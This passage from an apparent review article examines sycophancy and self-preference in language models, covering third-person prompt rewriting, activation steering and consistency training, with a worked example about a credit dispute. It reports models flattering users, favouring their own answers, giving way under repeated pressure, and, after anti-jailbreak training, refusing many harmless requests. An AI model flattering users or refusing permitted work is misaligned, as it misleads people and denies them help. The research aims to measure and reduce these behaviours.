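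These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose it is right in 190 of 200 such pairs and prefers its own answer in 180 of those 190. If it also prefers its own answer in 9 of the 10 pairs where it is wrong, then it is right in 180 of the 189 pairs where it prefers its own answer (95%), but it misses 90% of its own mistakes.

Even those failures may not be favouritism. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They define the bias as

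excess = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another's wrong answer),

where P is a probability and the competing answer is the same, better one in both cases. This is close to the control missing from *Creativity or Brute Force?*.

The table gives four of their results. These figures are based on the probability of a vote rather than a count of final verdicts, so they are not directly comparable with the 86% above.

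| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

When Roytburg and colleagues subtracted their control, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites an influential earlier study of summaries as showing that leading models recognise and favour their own writing. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated that study with their control, the evidence for favouritism disappeared. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

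Some bias seems to remain, especially in larger models. The excess for Qwen2.5 72B in mathematics is based on only 20 wrong answers, but the same model had an excess of 19.3 points on factual questions. An excess could also arise without favouritism if the control answers were worse than the judge's own, but the overall results were similar when the researchers used only control answers with the same wrong conclusion. For summaries and other tasks without an answer key, the researchers relied on uninvolved models to decide which answer was better, and those models may have their own biases.

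Researchers disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and the Qwen models often became more biased. Both studies mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The remaining preference may also have little to do with ownership. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes research suggesting that judges favour text that resembles what they have learned to write, whoever wrote it. Chen, Wei and colleagues presented the answers anonymously, so their judges were not responding to a label such as "your answer", and rewriting such a prompt in the third person would change nothing.

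## Rewriting the prompt in the third person

A developer can bring the third person into a prompt in two ways without retraining the model. One is to retell the user's problem as a story about "Person A", as Isley and colleagues did with Reddit disputes. The other is to tell the model to answer as a named third person, which is closer to distanced self-talk because it changes how the reasoner is described. Answering as somebody else makes some small models much harder to argue out of a position, but it doesn't seem to help them correct factual errors. Retelling the problem can stop a model from favouring the user, but it can also remove details a good adviser needs.

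### Answering as Andrew

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested the named third person in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. Their benchmark, SYCON-Bench, consists of 500 five-turn conversations in which a user keeps pressing a model to give way.

| Scenario | Conversations | What the model should do | How the user applies pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 100 | Defend a position the researchers chose | Repeats the same disagreement without giving reasons |
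| Stereotypes | 200 | Challenge a stereotype implied by the question | Cites personal experience, other people, studies and innate traits |
| False assumptions | 200 | Correct a factual error implied by the question | Expresses doubt, repeats the error and offers anecdotes |

The main score is the average number of turns, out of five, before the model first gives way. GPT-4o judged each reply.

The ordinary prompt described the model as a helpful assistant. The "You" prompt began "You are an independent thinker who values honesty and critical reasoning". The "Andrew" prompt told the model that it was Andrew, gave Andrew the same qualities and asked for Andrew's opinion. Hong and colleagues took the idea from the experiments in *Self-talk as a regulatory mechanism*. The prompt only loosely matches those experiments, because Andrew isn't the model's own name and the model was told to reply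 in the first person, as Andrew. The table shows the debate scores.

| Model | Ordinary | "You" | "Andrew" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 1.10 | 4.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 2.81 | 4.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 3.87 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 3.25 | 4.54 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.16 | 3.27 | 4.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.59 | 4.74 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 4.49 | 4.82 |
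| DeepSeek R1 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.93 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

The article reports that the third person reduces sycophancy by up to 63.8%, which appears to be Qwen2.5 7B's gain of 3.19 turns out of five. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the four smallest models gained between 0.62 and 3.19 turns, while the other seven gained at most 0.27. Most of those seven had little room to improve. Comparing "Andrew" with "You" can also mislead. DeepSeek R1 seems to gain almost a full turn from "Andrew", but only because it did worse with "You" than with the ordinary prompt.

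The gains were smaller on stereotypes. GPT-4o rose from 1.49 turns with "You" to 1.78 with "Andrew", and Claude from 2.69 to 3.13, but Gemma fell from 2.85 to 2.60. Telling the model to focus on ethical reasoning worked better, raising GPT-4o to 2.97 and Claude to 3.88.

In the false-assumptions scenario, the only one with factually correct answers, the "Andrew" prompt scored slightly lower than the "You" prompt for nine of the eleven models, but no model's scores differed significantly between prompts. The averages were 2.48 turns for "Andrew" and 2.58 for "You". A lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why scores didn't improve, because when Hong and colleagues asked models directly about assumptions the models had failed to correct, the models identified them as false 51% to 75% of the time.

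The debate result may therefore reflect firmness rather than better judgment. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, points out that the user in SYCON-Bench never offers a valid reason to change position. A model that ignored good arguments would score as well as one that resisted empty pressure. The user in the debates also makes no claim of their own, so the model has no user opinion to flatter.

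The "Andrew" prompt also combines a character with the third person. A prompt that said "You are Andrew. You are an independent thinker" would keep the character but drop the third-person description. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the third-person wording mattered or whether the models were just better at defending a position when given a character to play.

### Nadia's quarrel in four steps

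Retelling a user's problem takes more than replacing pronouns. Suppose Nadia sends a fuller account of her quarrel:

"I gathered the data for a report and wrote the first draft. My colleague Owen replaced the analysis chapter with his own, and his name comes first on the cover. I think he told our manager the whole thing was his idea, though I wasn't in the room. We share an office until June, so I don't want a fight. I've barely slept this week. Whose name should come first?"

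A developer could process this with a pipeline, a series of steps in which each passes its output to the next.

| Step | Output | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | Nadia gathered the data and wrote the first draft. Owen replaced one chapter. His name comes first. | What Nadia suspects about the manager |
| Neutralise the narrator | Person A gathered the data and wrote the first draft. Person B replaced one chapter and is named first. | Her wish to avoid a fight, and her lack of sleep |
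| Judge | Person A's name should come first. | Answers to questions the judge might have asked her |
| Address the user again | Your name should come first. | The verdict itself, if the rewording softens it |

The first step can mishandle Nadia's suspicion about Owen. If the pipeline drops it, the judge receives no account of what may be Owen's worst behaviour. If the pipeline shortens it to "Owen claimed the idea as his own", it presents a guess as a fact. The summary should include the claim as Nadia's suspicion and make clear that she didn't hear him say it. The model that extracts the facts also still reads Nadia's first-person account, so it may favour her when selecting what to keep. The judge would then receive a biased account in neutral language.

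A rewriting prompt from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* shows how much the second step can remove. The researchers used it to shorten Reddit posts to 100 words, hide the writer's age and gender, turn romantic partners into friends and delete any sign of whether the writer felt in the right. The posts stayed in the first person. The changes made sense for the study because they were meant to stop the stories from contradicting the information a model had about the participants. But in real advice, a marriage or a large age difference might affect who was in the wrong. If Owen were Nadia's supervisor, a summary that called them both "colleagues" would leave out something important.

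Let r stand for the rewriting and f for the judge. If the rewriting turns Nadia's account and a stranger's account of the same quarrel into identical text, then r(g(x)) = r(x), and so

f(r(g(x))) = f(r(x)).

If the pipeline rewrites the first-person and third-person versions of a prompt into the same text, any judge that gives the same answer to the same text will judge them alike, however poor its judgment. The judge also can't use any other information that the rewriting hides. In practice, rewriting is less reliable, and some models treat a third-person story as the user's own anyway, as the later version of ELEPHANT noted.

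In the third step, the judge answers the question about the cover, but Nadia may also need to know what to do next. Complaining to the manager might be good advice for Person A but bad advice for someone who has to share an office with Owen until June. The judge can't ask her about this either. A safer pipeline would first check her original message for distress, then keep her aims in a separate note for the final step. Turning a statement into a question can also leave out what the user is about to do.

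Isley and colleagues found that models mostly kept their verdicts when they only revised the tone of a finished answer, which supports putting the rewording last. But those models were revising ordinary answers to first-person posts. A third-person pipeline also has to turn "Person A" back into "you" and fit the advice to Nadia's aims, which gives it more chances to change the verdict. A developer could catch some of these changes by comparing the verdicts before and after the rewording.

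### Which edit does the work

A third-person rewrite often changes other wording too. In a study of simulated opinion surveys, *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) separated the two kinds of change. They gave three models 5,441 invented profiles, based on the people in a large American election survey, and had the models answer ten of the survey's questions on subjects such as refugees and gun regulation. The models tended to give socially approved answers more often than real people did.

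The researchers measured this tendency on nine of the questions with

desirability gap = (model's average − people's average) / range of the scale,

where higher scores mean more approved answers. When the answers had no natural order, they compared how often the model and people chose the approved one. If the model chose it 80% of the time and people 60%, the gap would be 0.20.

The rewritten prompt asked how "this respondent" would answer, instead of asking for the model's opinion as that person. On four questions, the rewrite also replaced loaded words or changed the answer labels, so the researchers also tested those four with only the third-person edit. The table shows the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, and how each rewrite changed it. Negative changes are improvements.

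| Model | Original gap | Third person only | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.314 | −0.064 | −0.065 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.178 | +0.029 | +0.043 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.198 | −0.043 | −0.050 |

The last two columns look alike partly because six of the nine questions had only the third-person edit in both versions. On the other three, which are a better test, the third person alone reduced the gap by 0.077 for the small Llama model and 0.096 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 0.080 and 0.118 for all the edits together. The third person therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in these two models, although three questions is a very small sample. Across all nine questions, the large Llama model did not reliably improve with either rewrite.

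A smaller gap doesn't mean better judgment, because the aim was to reproduce what people say, including their prejudices. A model could improve its score by giving less tolerant answers. The approved answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so part of the change may have been political.

### Three explanations that the survey can't separate

Chapala and colleagues suggest three reasons why the third person might help. A question about someone else may look less like a test of the model's own views. The model may defer less to the user, because it is no longer stating an opinion that the user might dislike. Or it may stop playing a character and start predicting what such a person would say. Third-person wording could have all three effects at once, so we can't tell which one is responsible just by finding which edit to the prompt mattered.

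The result from another of their prompts counts slightly against the first explanation. This prompt assured the model that nobody would judge its answers, which should have narrowed the gap if fear of judgment, or something that works like it, was the problem. Instead, GPT-4.1-mini's gap grew by 0.065. The researchers suggest that the assurance may have drawn attention to the possibility of being judged.

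There is more direct evidence for deference, though it comes from other tasks. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal state into simpler features. They looked for the features that best distinguished prompts such as "I think the answer is A" from prompts such as "My friend thinks the answer is A". They then strengthened a feature while the model was working, using

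new state = old state + α × d,

where d is the direction of the feature and α is how strongly they pushed.

In the SYCON-Bench debates, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B normally held its position for 3.18 turns. Strengthening the first-person feature reduced this to 2.62 turns, and strengthening the third-person feature raised it to 3.95. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same changes reduced it from 2.77 turns to 2.63 and raised it to 3.49. Across this and other tests of sycophancy, steering features linked to being addressed had a significant effect in the expected direction in 112 of 120 comparisons on chat models, but in only 4 of 64 on pretrained models. Steering random features had no such effect.

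When Sun and colleagues trained a model on conversations that labelled the user "John", it was about as sycophantic towards people with other names as towards John. So changing the user's name would probably achieve little if the model could still detect that someone was speaking to it. However, in Llama the first-person feature was also the best at detecting the usual chat format, so it may represent conversation in general. The experiment also doesn't show that rewriting a prompt works by changing these features.

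The third explanation, that the model predicts instead of role-playing, fits the survey better than the debates. In the survey, asking what a respondent would say removes a character the model was playing, while the "Andrew" prompt in the debates adds one. Lee and colleagues suggested that first-person wording may bring out preferences a model acquired in training. This would also fit the survey, since those preferences could interfere with predicting someone else's answer.

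### Whether events seem milder from outside

None of these explanations involves emotion, which is central to the usual account of distanced self-talk in people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) provides the closest evidence from models. It asked eight models to rate 270 everyday situations on 17 scales, such as how unpleasant, unfair or demanding each one was. Each situation came with one of 15 named emotions. One version of the prompt began "Imagine you are a person who" and the other "Consider a person who".

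Some models rated bad situations as milder in the third person. The researchers measured the size of each change with Cliff's delta,

δ = P(first-person rating is higher) − P(third-person rating is higher),

where P is the probability for two randomly chosen ratings. For situations involving guilt, Muse Glimmer 30B's ratings of effort had a δ of 0.87, so the first-person ratings were nearly always higher. It also rated situations involving guilt as less unfair in the third person, and situations involving anger as less unpleasant.

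The detailed results don't support the main text's description of this softening as consistent. Of the 255 combinations of an emotion and a scale, the wording significantly changed 38 for Muse, ten each for DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4, one for Gemini 3.7 Flash and none for the other four models. Every significant change in effort was a decrease in the third person, but other changes went in opposite directions. Muse's ratings of understanding were higher for other people's situations than for its own imagined ones, while Phi-4's were lower.

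This resembles the human finding that painful memories feel less painful when people refer to themselves by name. But people were rating their own feelings, while the models were rating a described situation, and the study does not claim that models experience emotions. Milder ratings also aren't evidence of better reasoning. They could do harm in a pipeline if a model treated Nadia's sleepless week as less serious because the prompt called her Person A.

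Softening also cannot explain all the effects of the third person in models. "I believe" influences models more than "they believe" does, even on exam questions, which contain no distressing event to soften.

### An experiment to tell them apart

To separate these explanations, researchers would need disputes with a correct answer. They could give Nadia's company a rule that whoever writes the first draft comes first, which makes Nadia right. In half the cases, the rule would instead favour whoever writes the final analysis, so a model couldn't score well by always siding with her or always opposing her. They would then tell each story in both the first and third person and vary one other thing at a time.

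| Explanation | What to vary | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Less sense of being evaluated | Whether the prompt mentions an examiner | The third person helps more when there is an examiner |
| Less deference | Whether Nadia says she wants the wrong verdict | The third person helps more when she does |
| Prediction instead of role-play | Whether the model predicts Andrew's verdict or answers as Andrew | Prediction helps even when the story stays in the first person |
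| Milder appraisal | Whether the story describes the same events calmly or with distress | The third person helps more with the distressing version |

For deference, the result to look at is

(T₁ − F₁) − (T₀ − F₀),

where T and F are accuracy in the third and first person, and the subscripts show whether Nadia asks for the wrong verdict (1) or expresses no wish (0). Suppose the third person raises accuracy from 60% to 80% when she asks for the wrong verdict, but only from 78% to 82% when she doesn't. The difference is 16 points, which would suggest that most of the benefit comes from reducing deference.

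The emotional explanation needs further testing in models, as it does in people. Researchers could describe the events more calmly while keeping the same grammatical person, and see whether the model's severity ratings and accuracy both changed. To test deference more directly, they could use Sun and colleagues' method to strengthen the first-person feature while the model reads a third-person story. If this removed the benefit of the third person, and strengthening an unrelated feature did not, that would be good evidence that the rewrite had worked by making the model respond less to being addressed.

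## Training a model to give the same answer across framings

Rewriting prompts doesn't change the model, so a developer has to do it for every request. A developer can instead train the model so that its answers depend less on framing. Four methods of consistency training have reduced sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, usually with only a small loss of accuracy. No published study appears to have used any of them to train a model to give the same verdict on a quarrel whether it is the user's or a stranger's. That would be harder, because the right reply to Nadia about her own quarrel would be worded differently from the right reply to someone else asking about it.

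### Making the user's opinion uninformative

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on claims known to be true or false. They took labelled examples from public datasets, such as a film review marked as positive, and turned each into a true claim (the review is positive) or a false one (it is not). They added an invented user, a professor of linguistics, who agreed or disagreed with the claim. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so training did not favour agreeing with the professor.

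A model can learn this only if it can tell which claims are true, because otherwise the target answers look random. So the researchers tested each model on the claims without the opinions and removed the claims it got wrong. When they skipped this step, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training.

On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the trained models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Before training, the models also tended to accept absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user endorsed them. After training, the larger models almost always rejected these sums, but the smallest accepted all of them. The test contained no true sums, so a model that rejected every claim would also have scored perfectly. Scores on general benchmarks did not fall.

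### Copying the answer to a plain question

Wei and colleagues' method needs known correct answers, and Nadia's quarrel doesn't have one. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) removes that need by using the model's own answers as targets. The method has three steps.

1. Give the model a plain question, which serves as the reference prompt, and save its answer y, including its reasoning.
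2. Add a cue to the question, such as a sentence in which the user suggests that the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer y to the altered prompt.

The third step minimises

loss = −log p(y | altered prompt).

If the model gives the saved answer a probability of 20% on the altered prompt, the loss is about 1.6. At 80%, it is about 0.2. In practice, the training works on one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The cue points to a randomly chosen option, which is sometimes the right one, so the model can't succeed by always contradicting the user.

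Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such prompts, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They tested it on different sets of questions and on eight kinds of cue that it had not seen in training. For most cues, they measured

effect of the cue = P(wrong answer | cue) − P(same wrong answer | no cue),

where the wrong answer is the one that the cue favours. A control model received further training on its own answers to plain questions. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

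| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two answers to compare | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight new cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

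The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the new cues fell by 37%. The control also helped somewhat, so a fairer estimate for the new cues is the fall from 38 to 27, or about 29%. The effect of answer order was hard to correct because order adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. It also has no neutral version to use as a reference, since two answers always come in some order.

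Accuracy on plain questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it fell about as much in the control (to 61.1%). There was a clearer drop, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake. The model had apparently learned to disregard users in some cases where it should have followed them.

One further test matters for ownership framing. The researchers reworded each of 600 questions in ten ways and measured how much the answers varied, using the entropy

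H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the ten rewordings that received a given answer. H is zero when all ten answers agree. It was 1.01 before training and 1.10 afterwards, the same as in the control. Learning to ignore a user's suggestion therefore didn't make the model steadier when the question itself was reworded. A third-person retelling rewords the whole story, so training on suggested answers may do little for it.

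### Matching internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared that method with one that works on the model's internal states. Activation consistency training minimises

loss = average of ‖h(altered prompt) − h(reference prompt)‖²,

where h is the internal state at a given layer and token, and the double bars measure the distance between two states. The reference states come from the model before training and stay fixed. Suppose the altered prompt begins with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then gives the question. Training pushes the model to process the question as if that opening were absent.

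The two prompts have different lengths, so the method compares only the tokens in the longest ending they share, which here is the question. Training on all positions had made the model's behaviour unstable.

The researchers tested both methods on five models, using exam questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer and, in brackets, its accuracy on questions without a suggested answer.

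| Model | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% (61.0%) | 61.7% (61.6%) | 64.0% (58.6%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% (76.9%) | 80.0% (78.7%) | 82.4% (77.7%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% (65.9%) | 74.0% (66.0%) | 73.3% (66.5%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% (81.4%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 80.1% (83.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% (90.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |

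The two methods did about equally well on the Gemma models. Gemini, already the least sycophantic, gained little from either. The results also show why the targets should come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers saved from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4% and it became more sycophantic.

Consistency training had a larger drawback when it was used against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. After training on saved answers, Gemini resisted nearly all the attacks in one test. But on one set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

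For sycophancy, training and testing used the same kind of cue, so this study doesn't show whether the effect carries over to new cues. When the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B on saved answers, its answers to the two prompts became more consistent, even though its internal states for those prompts moved further apart.

### Scoring the model's own attempts

A model trained on saved answers practises continuing text that it wrote for a different prompt. In use it has to continue whatever it has just written, including a sentence that has started to drift towards the user's opinion. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, addressed this by letting the model answer the altered prompt itself during training. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the reference prompt and scores the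 answer token by token. For each token,

δ = log p(token | altered prompt) − log p(token | reference prompt),

where the first probability comes from the model in training and the second from the teacher. Training reduces the average of δ over the model's own answers, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.

Suppose the user has suggested C. The model gives "C" a probability of 60% and "D" 20%, while the teacher gives "C" 10% and "D" 80%. If the model writes "C", δ is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes "C" less likely. If it writes "D", δ is about −1.4, and training makes "D" more likely.

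Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, Nemotron 30B and gpt-oss-20b on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 new pairs. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on saved answers and 8.1% after the new method. Some of the remaining errors weren't caused by the user's suggestion, because models sometimes pick the same wrong answer without it. The effect of the suggestion alone fell to between 1 and 3 percentage points.

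Training on saved answers also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original. Chua and colleagues had found almost no loss from training on saved answers, but they used a different model, and half of their training data consisted of ordinary instructions. The new method's main drawback is that it takes more computing time, because the model has to write new answers at every step and the teacher has to score them. The test prompts had the same format as the training prompts, so the sycophancy results again don't show whether the method works on new kinds of cue.

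### Matching how often a verdict appears

All three methods try to make the whole response, or the processing behind it, the same. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, matched only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. The behaviour might be giving the answer that a cue favours. A program marks each response with T = 1 if it shows the behaviour and T = 0 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning then uses

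reward = −(rate on altered prompt − rate on reference prompt) × (T − rate on altered prompt).

If a model follows the cue in 40% of its responses to the altered prompt but gives that answer in 5% of its responses to the reference prompt, each response that follows the cue receives a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and each response that doesn't follow it receives 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge.

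The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on prompts that included a cue, someone else's argument for a wrong answer. They then tested both models on very hard exam questions with that cue and five new ones, including a suggestion by the user. On the trained cue, training on saved answers reduced cue-following more than rate matching did. On the new cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama. For gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching reduced average cue-following on the new cues, because training on saved answers made the model much worse at abandoning a wrong answer that the prompt presented as the model's own.

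Accuracy without a cue did not change significantly, but no model scored above 18%, so the questions were too hard to reveal much. Rate matching mostly preserved the models' tendency to mention a cue that had changed their answer, while training on saved answers suppressed it.

Rate matching needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for the older method. But it used much more computing, because it sampled 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all.

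### Training pairs from Nadia's quarrel

A developer could apply these methods to ownership by using the strangers' quarrel as the reference prompt and the user's quarrel as the altered one. A version in which Owen is the user would also be worth adding.

| Who is asking | How the story begins | Reply if Nadia should come first |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider (reference) | Nadia gathered the data. Owen replaced a chapter. | Nadia's name should come first. |
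| Nadia | I gathered the data. Owen replaced a chapter. | Your name should come first. |
| Owen | Nadia gathered the data. I replaced a chapter. | Nadia's name should come first. |

Owen's version has the same purpose as the randomly chosen cues in Chua and colleagues' experiment. If every example involved a user who was less right than she thought, the model could do well by siding against users in general. Including both versions prevents this, because any verdict favours one user and goes against the other. The stories should also vary in wording. When Chua and colleagues trained on a single phrasing of the user's suggestion, new cues kept 80% of their original effect, compared with 63% when they trained on many phrasings.

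Before the saved answer can serve as the target, its pronouns and names must be changed to suit the user. In the notation for equivariance, the changed answer is g′(y). For example, the model may have told the outsider, "Nadia's name should come first. She could ask Owen to change the cover." Training it to repeat this to Nadia would teach it to talk about her as if she were absent, and to use a name that her message never mentions.

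Internal states don't line up token by token either. "Nadia" may take up more tokens than "I", which shifts every later token, and a natural retelling changes much more than one word. The prompts may still share an ending, such as "Whose name should come first?" But when Nadia is asking, the internal state at that point has to encode that the user gathered the data, or the model couldn't answer "your name". Training that state to be closer to the state from the outsider's prompt would work against this. And if Nadia asked "Should my name come first?" and the outsider asked "Should her name come first?", only the last three words would match.

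Token-by-token scoring has a similar problem. Suppose the model gives "Your" a probability of 50% and begins its reply to Nadia with it. The teacher has read the outsider's version, in which the person asking has no part in the quarrel, and might give "Your" only 1%. Then δ is log 50, or about 3.9. This penalty is more than twice the one for the wrong exam answer in the earlier example, and the model would be learning to avoid a correct pronoun.

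The problem is smaller when the framing concerns the model's own work. The reference prompt could say that another AI system wrote Owen's chapter, and the altered prompt could say that the model wrote it. The same person is asking in both cases, so most of the saved answer would still fit.

### Three ways to handle the difference in wording

Nobody appears to have tested solutions to this problem on personal disputes, so the claims below are inferences from how the methods work.

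The most direct solution is to re-voice the saved answer. A model would change "Nadia's name should come first" to "Your name should come first", and training would minimise

loss = −log p(re-voiced answer | user's version).

This needs only ordinary fine-tuning. As in the rewriting pipeline, the verdict could change in the process, so the developer should discard any pair in which it does. A bigger drawback is that training would copy everything else about the original answer along with the verdict. A model may be blunter about a stranger than it should be to someone who is upset, and it has no reason to ask an outsider what Nadia wants.

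A developer could avoid this by using the reward from Imran and colleagues to match only the verdict. Let T = 1 when a reply puts Nadia first. Suppose the model puts her first in 80% of its replies to her but in only 50% of its replies to the outsider. A reply to Nadia that puts her first then gets a reward of −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06, and one that puts Owen first gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The reward doesn't depend on how kindly the model expresses its verdict. If there are more than two possible verdicts, such as equal credit, the developer can apply the formula to each verdict separately and add the rewards.

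The weak point is the program that reads the verdict. If it ignores differences in severity, as the automatic judge in Isley and colleagues' study did, the model could keep favouring users with milder verdicts without losing any reward.

The third option is to reward agreement between the verdicts without treating either version as the reference. If the model favours Nadia with probability p in one version and q in the other, two sampled replies agree with probability

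agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This reward also pushes the model towards certainty, even about quarrels in which both sides have a good case. If p and q are both 60%, the framing makes no difference, yet two replies agree only 52% of the time. The model can raise that to 100% by always choosing the same side. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a related outcome, in which models trained on moral dilemmas became more decisive but also more pliable. The comparison is loose because the reward there came from the model's own judgments of its arguments.

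Rate matching can also pull both versions towards their average. Rates of 80% and 50% would then meet at about 65%, and the training would stop there. But averaging gives the user's version as much influence as the outsider's, which is a mistake if the first-person verdicts contain little information. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) took two open models that had been through ordinary preference training and tested them on 1,591 disputes, each told by both parties. OLMo 3 7B told both parties that they were not at fault in 87.6% of the disputes, and Tülu 3 8B did so in 99.4%. Tülu's first-person verdict was almost the same whatever the facts, so averaging it with the outsider's verdict would mostly make the result more lenient.

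| Solution | What training matches | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-voice the answer | The whole reply, with pronouns changed | A reliable rewriter | Copies a tone meant for an outsider |
| Match the verdict | How often each verdict appears | A reliable reader of verdicts, and many samples | Misses differences of degree |
| Reward agreement | Whether two replies agree | A reliable reader of verdicts, and pairs of replies | Pushes the model towards certainty |

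Matching the verdict seems best for disputes, because it constrains only the part of the answer that should stay the same across framings. Re-voicing takes fewer resources and would be a sensible first experiment. Both methods assume that the outsider's verdict should be the target.

### Training that used third-person rewrites

The closest direct evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*. Their method used third-person rewrites to produce some of its training answers, and they tested the trained models on new first-person posts. (Li and colleagues' dialectical alignment also trained a model in two roles, but those were an agent and its reviewer.)

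The researchers started from the idea that models flatter users partly because they neglect the other people affected. For each post, a frozen copy of the model lists the people with a stake and picks the three most relevant. In Nadia's case, these might be Owen, their manager and a colleague who relies on the report. The model being trained then writes ten candidate answers. Some respond to the original post, some speak from the viewpoint of an affected person, and some respond to a third-person rewrite of the post, a technique the researchers took from Cheng and colleagues.

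Next, the frozen copy classifies each answer as endorsing or criticising the user's action. It simulates whether each affected person, and the user, would veto that stance. An answer that nobody vetoes counts as better than one that somebody does. Training on these pairs minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (G₁ − G₂)) − α × (log p(better answer) / its length).

G₁ and G₂ measure how much training has raised the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers, respectively, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term widens the gap between the two answers. The second makes the better answer's exact words more likely, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. Both terms use the original first-person post as the prompt, so an answer written about a stranger can become the target for a reply to the user, but only if it passes the vetoes. The model isn't required to match its third-person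 verdict.

The researchers trained and tested a separate model for each kind of post. The target in every row of the table is zero.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a writer whom the crowd blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both parties to the same dispute | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap from the human endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

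In the Reddit disputes, the trained model cleared fewer of the writers whom the crowd had blamed than any prompting method did, including third-person rewriting at the time of answering. Training didn't significantly change Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following test. The answers that the 8B model generated and judged also worked as training data for a 32B model, so the larger model can be trained without repeating the compute-heavy simulation.

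Part of the improvement came from the model becoming harsher in general. The trained model also wrongly blamed more of the writers whom the crowd had cleared, although its combined score for both kinds of writer was still the best. On disputes told by both parties, Qwen3 8B blamed both about as often as it cleared both after training. If both rates were near 26.6%, it gave the two parties opposite verdicts in at most about half of the disputes. Tossing a coin for each account would give similar results, clearing both parties in 25% of disputes, blaming both in 25% and giving opposite verdicts in 50%. The combined score suggests that the model identified who was at fault better than a coin toss would, but the fall from 62.9% to 26.6% is not enough to show this.

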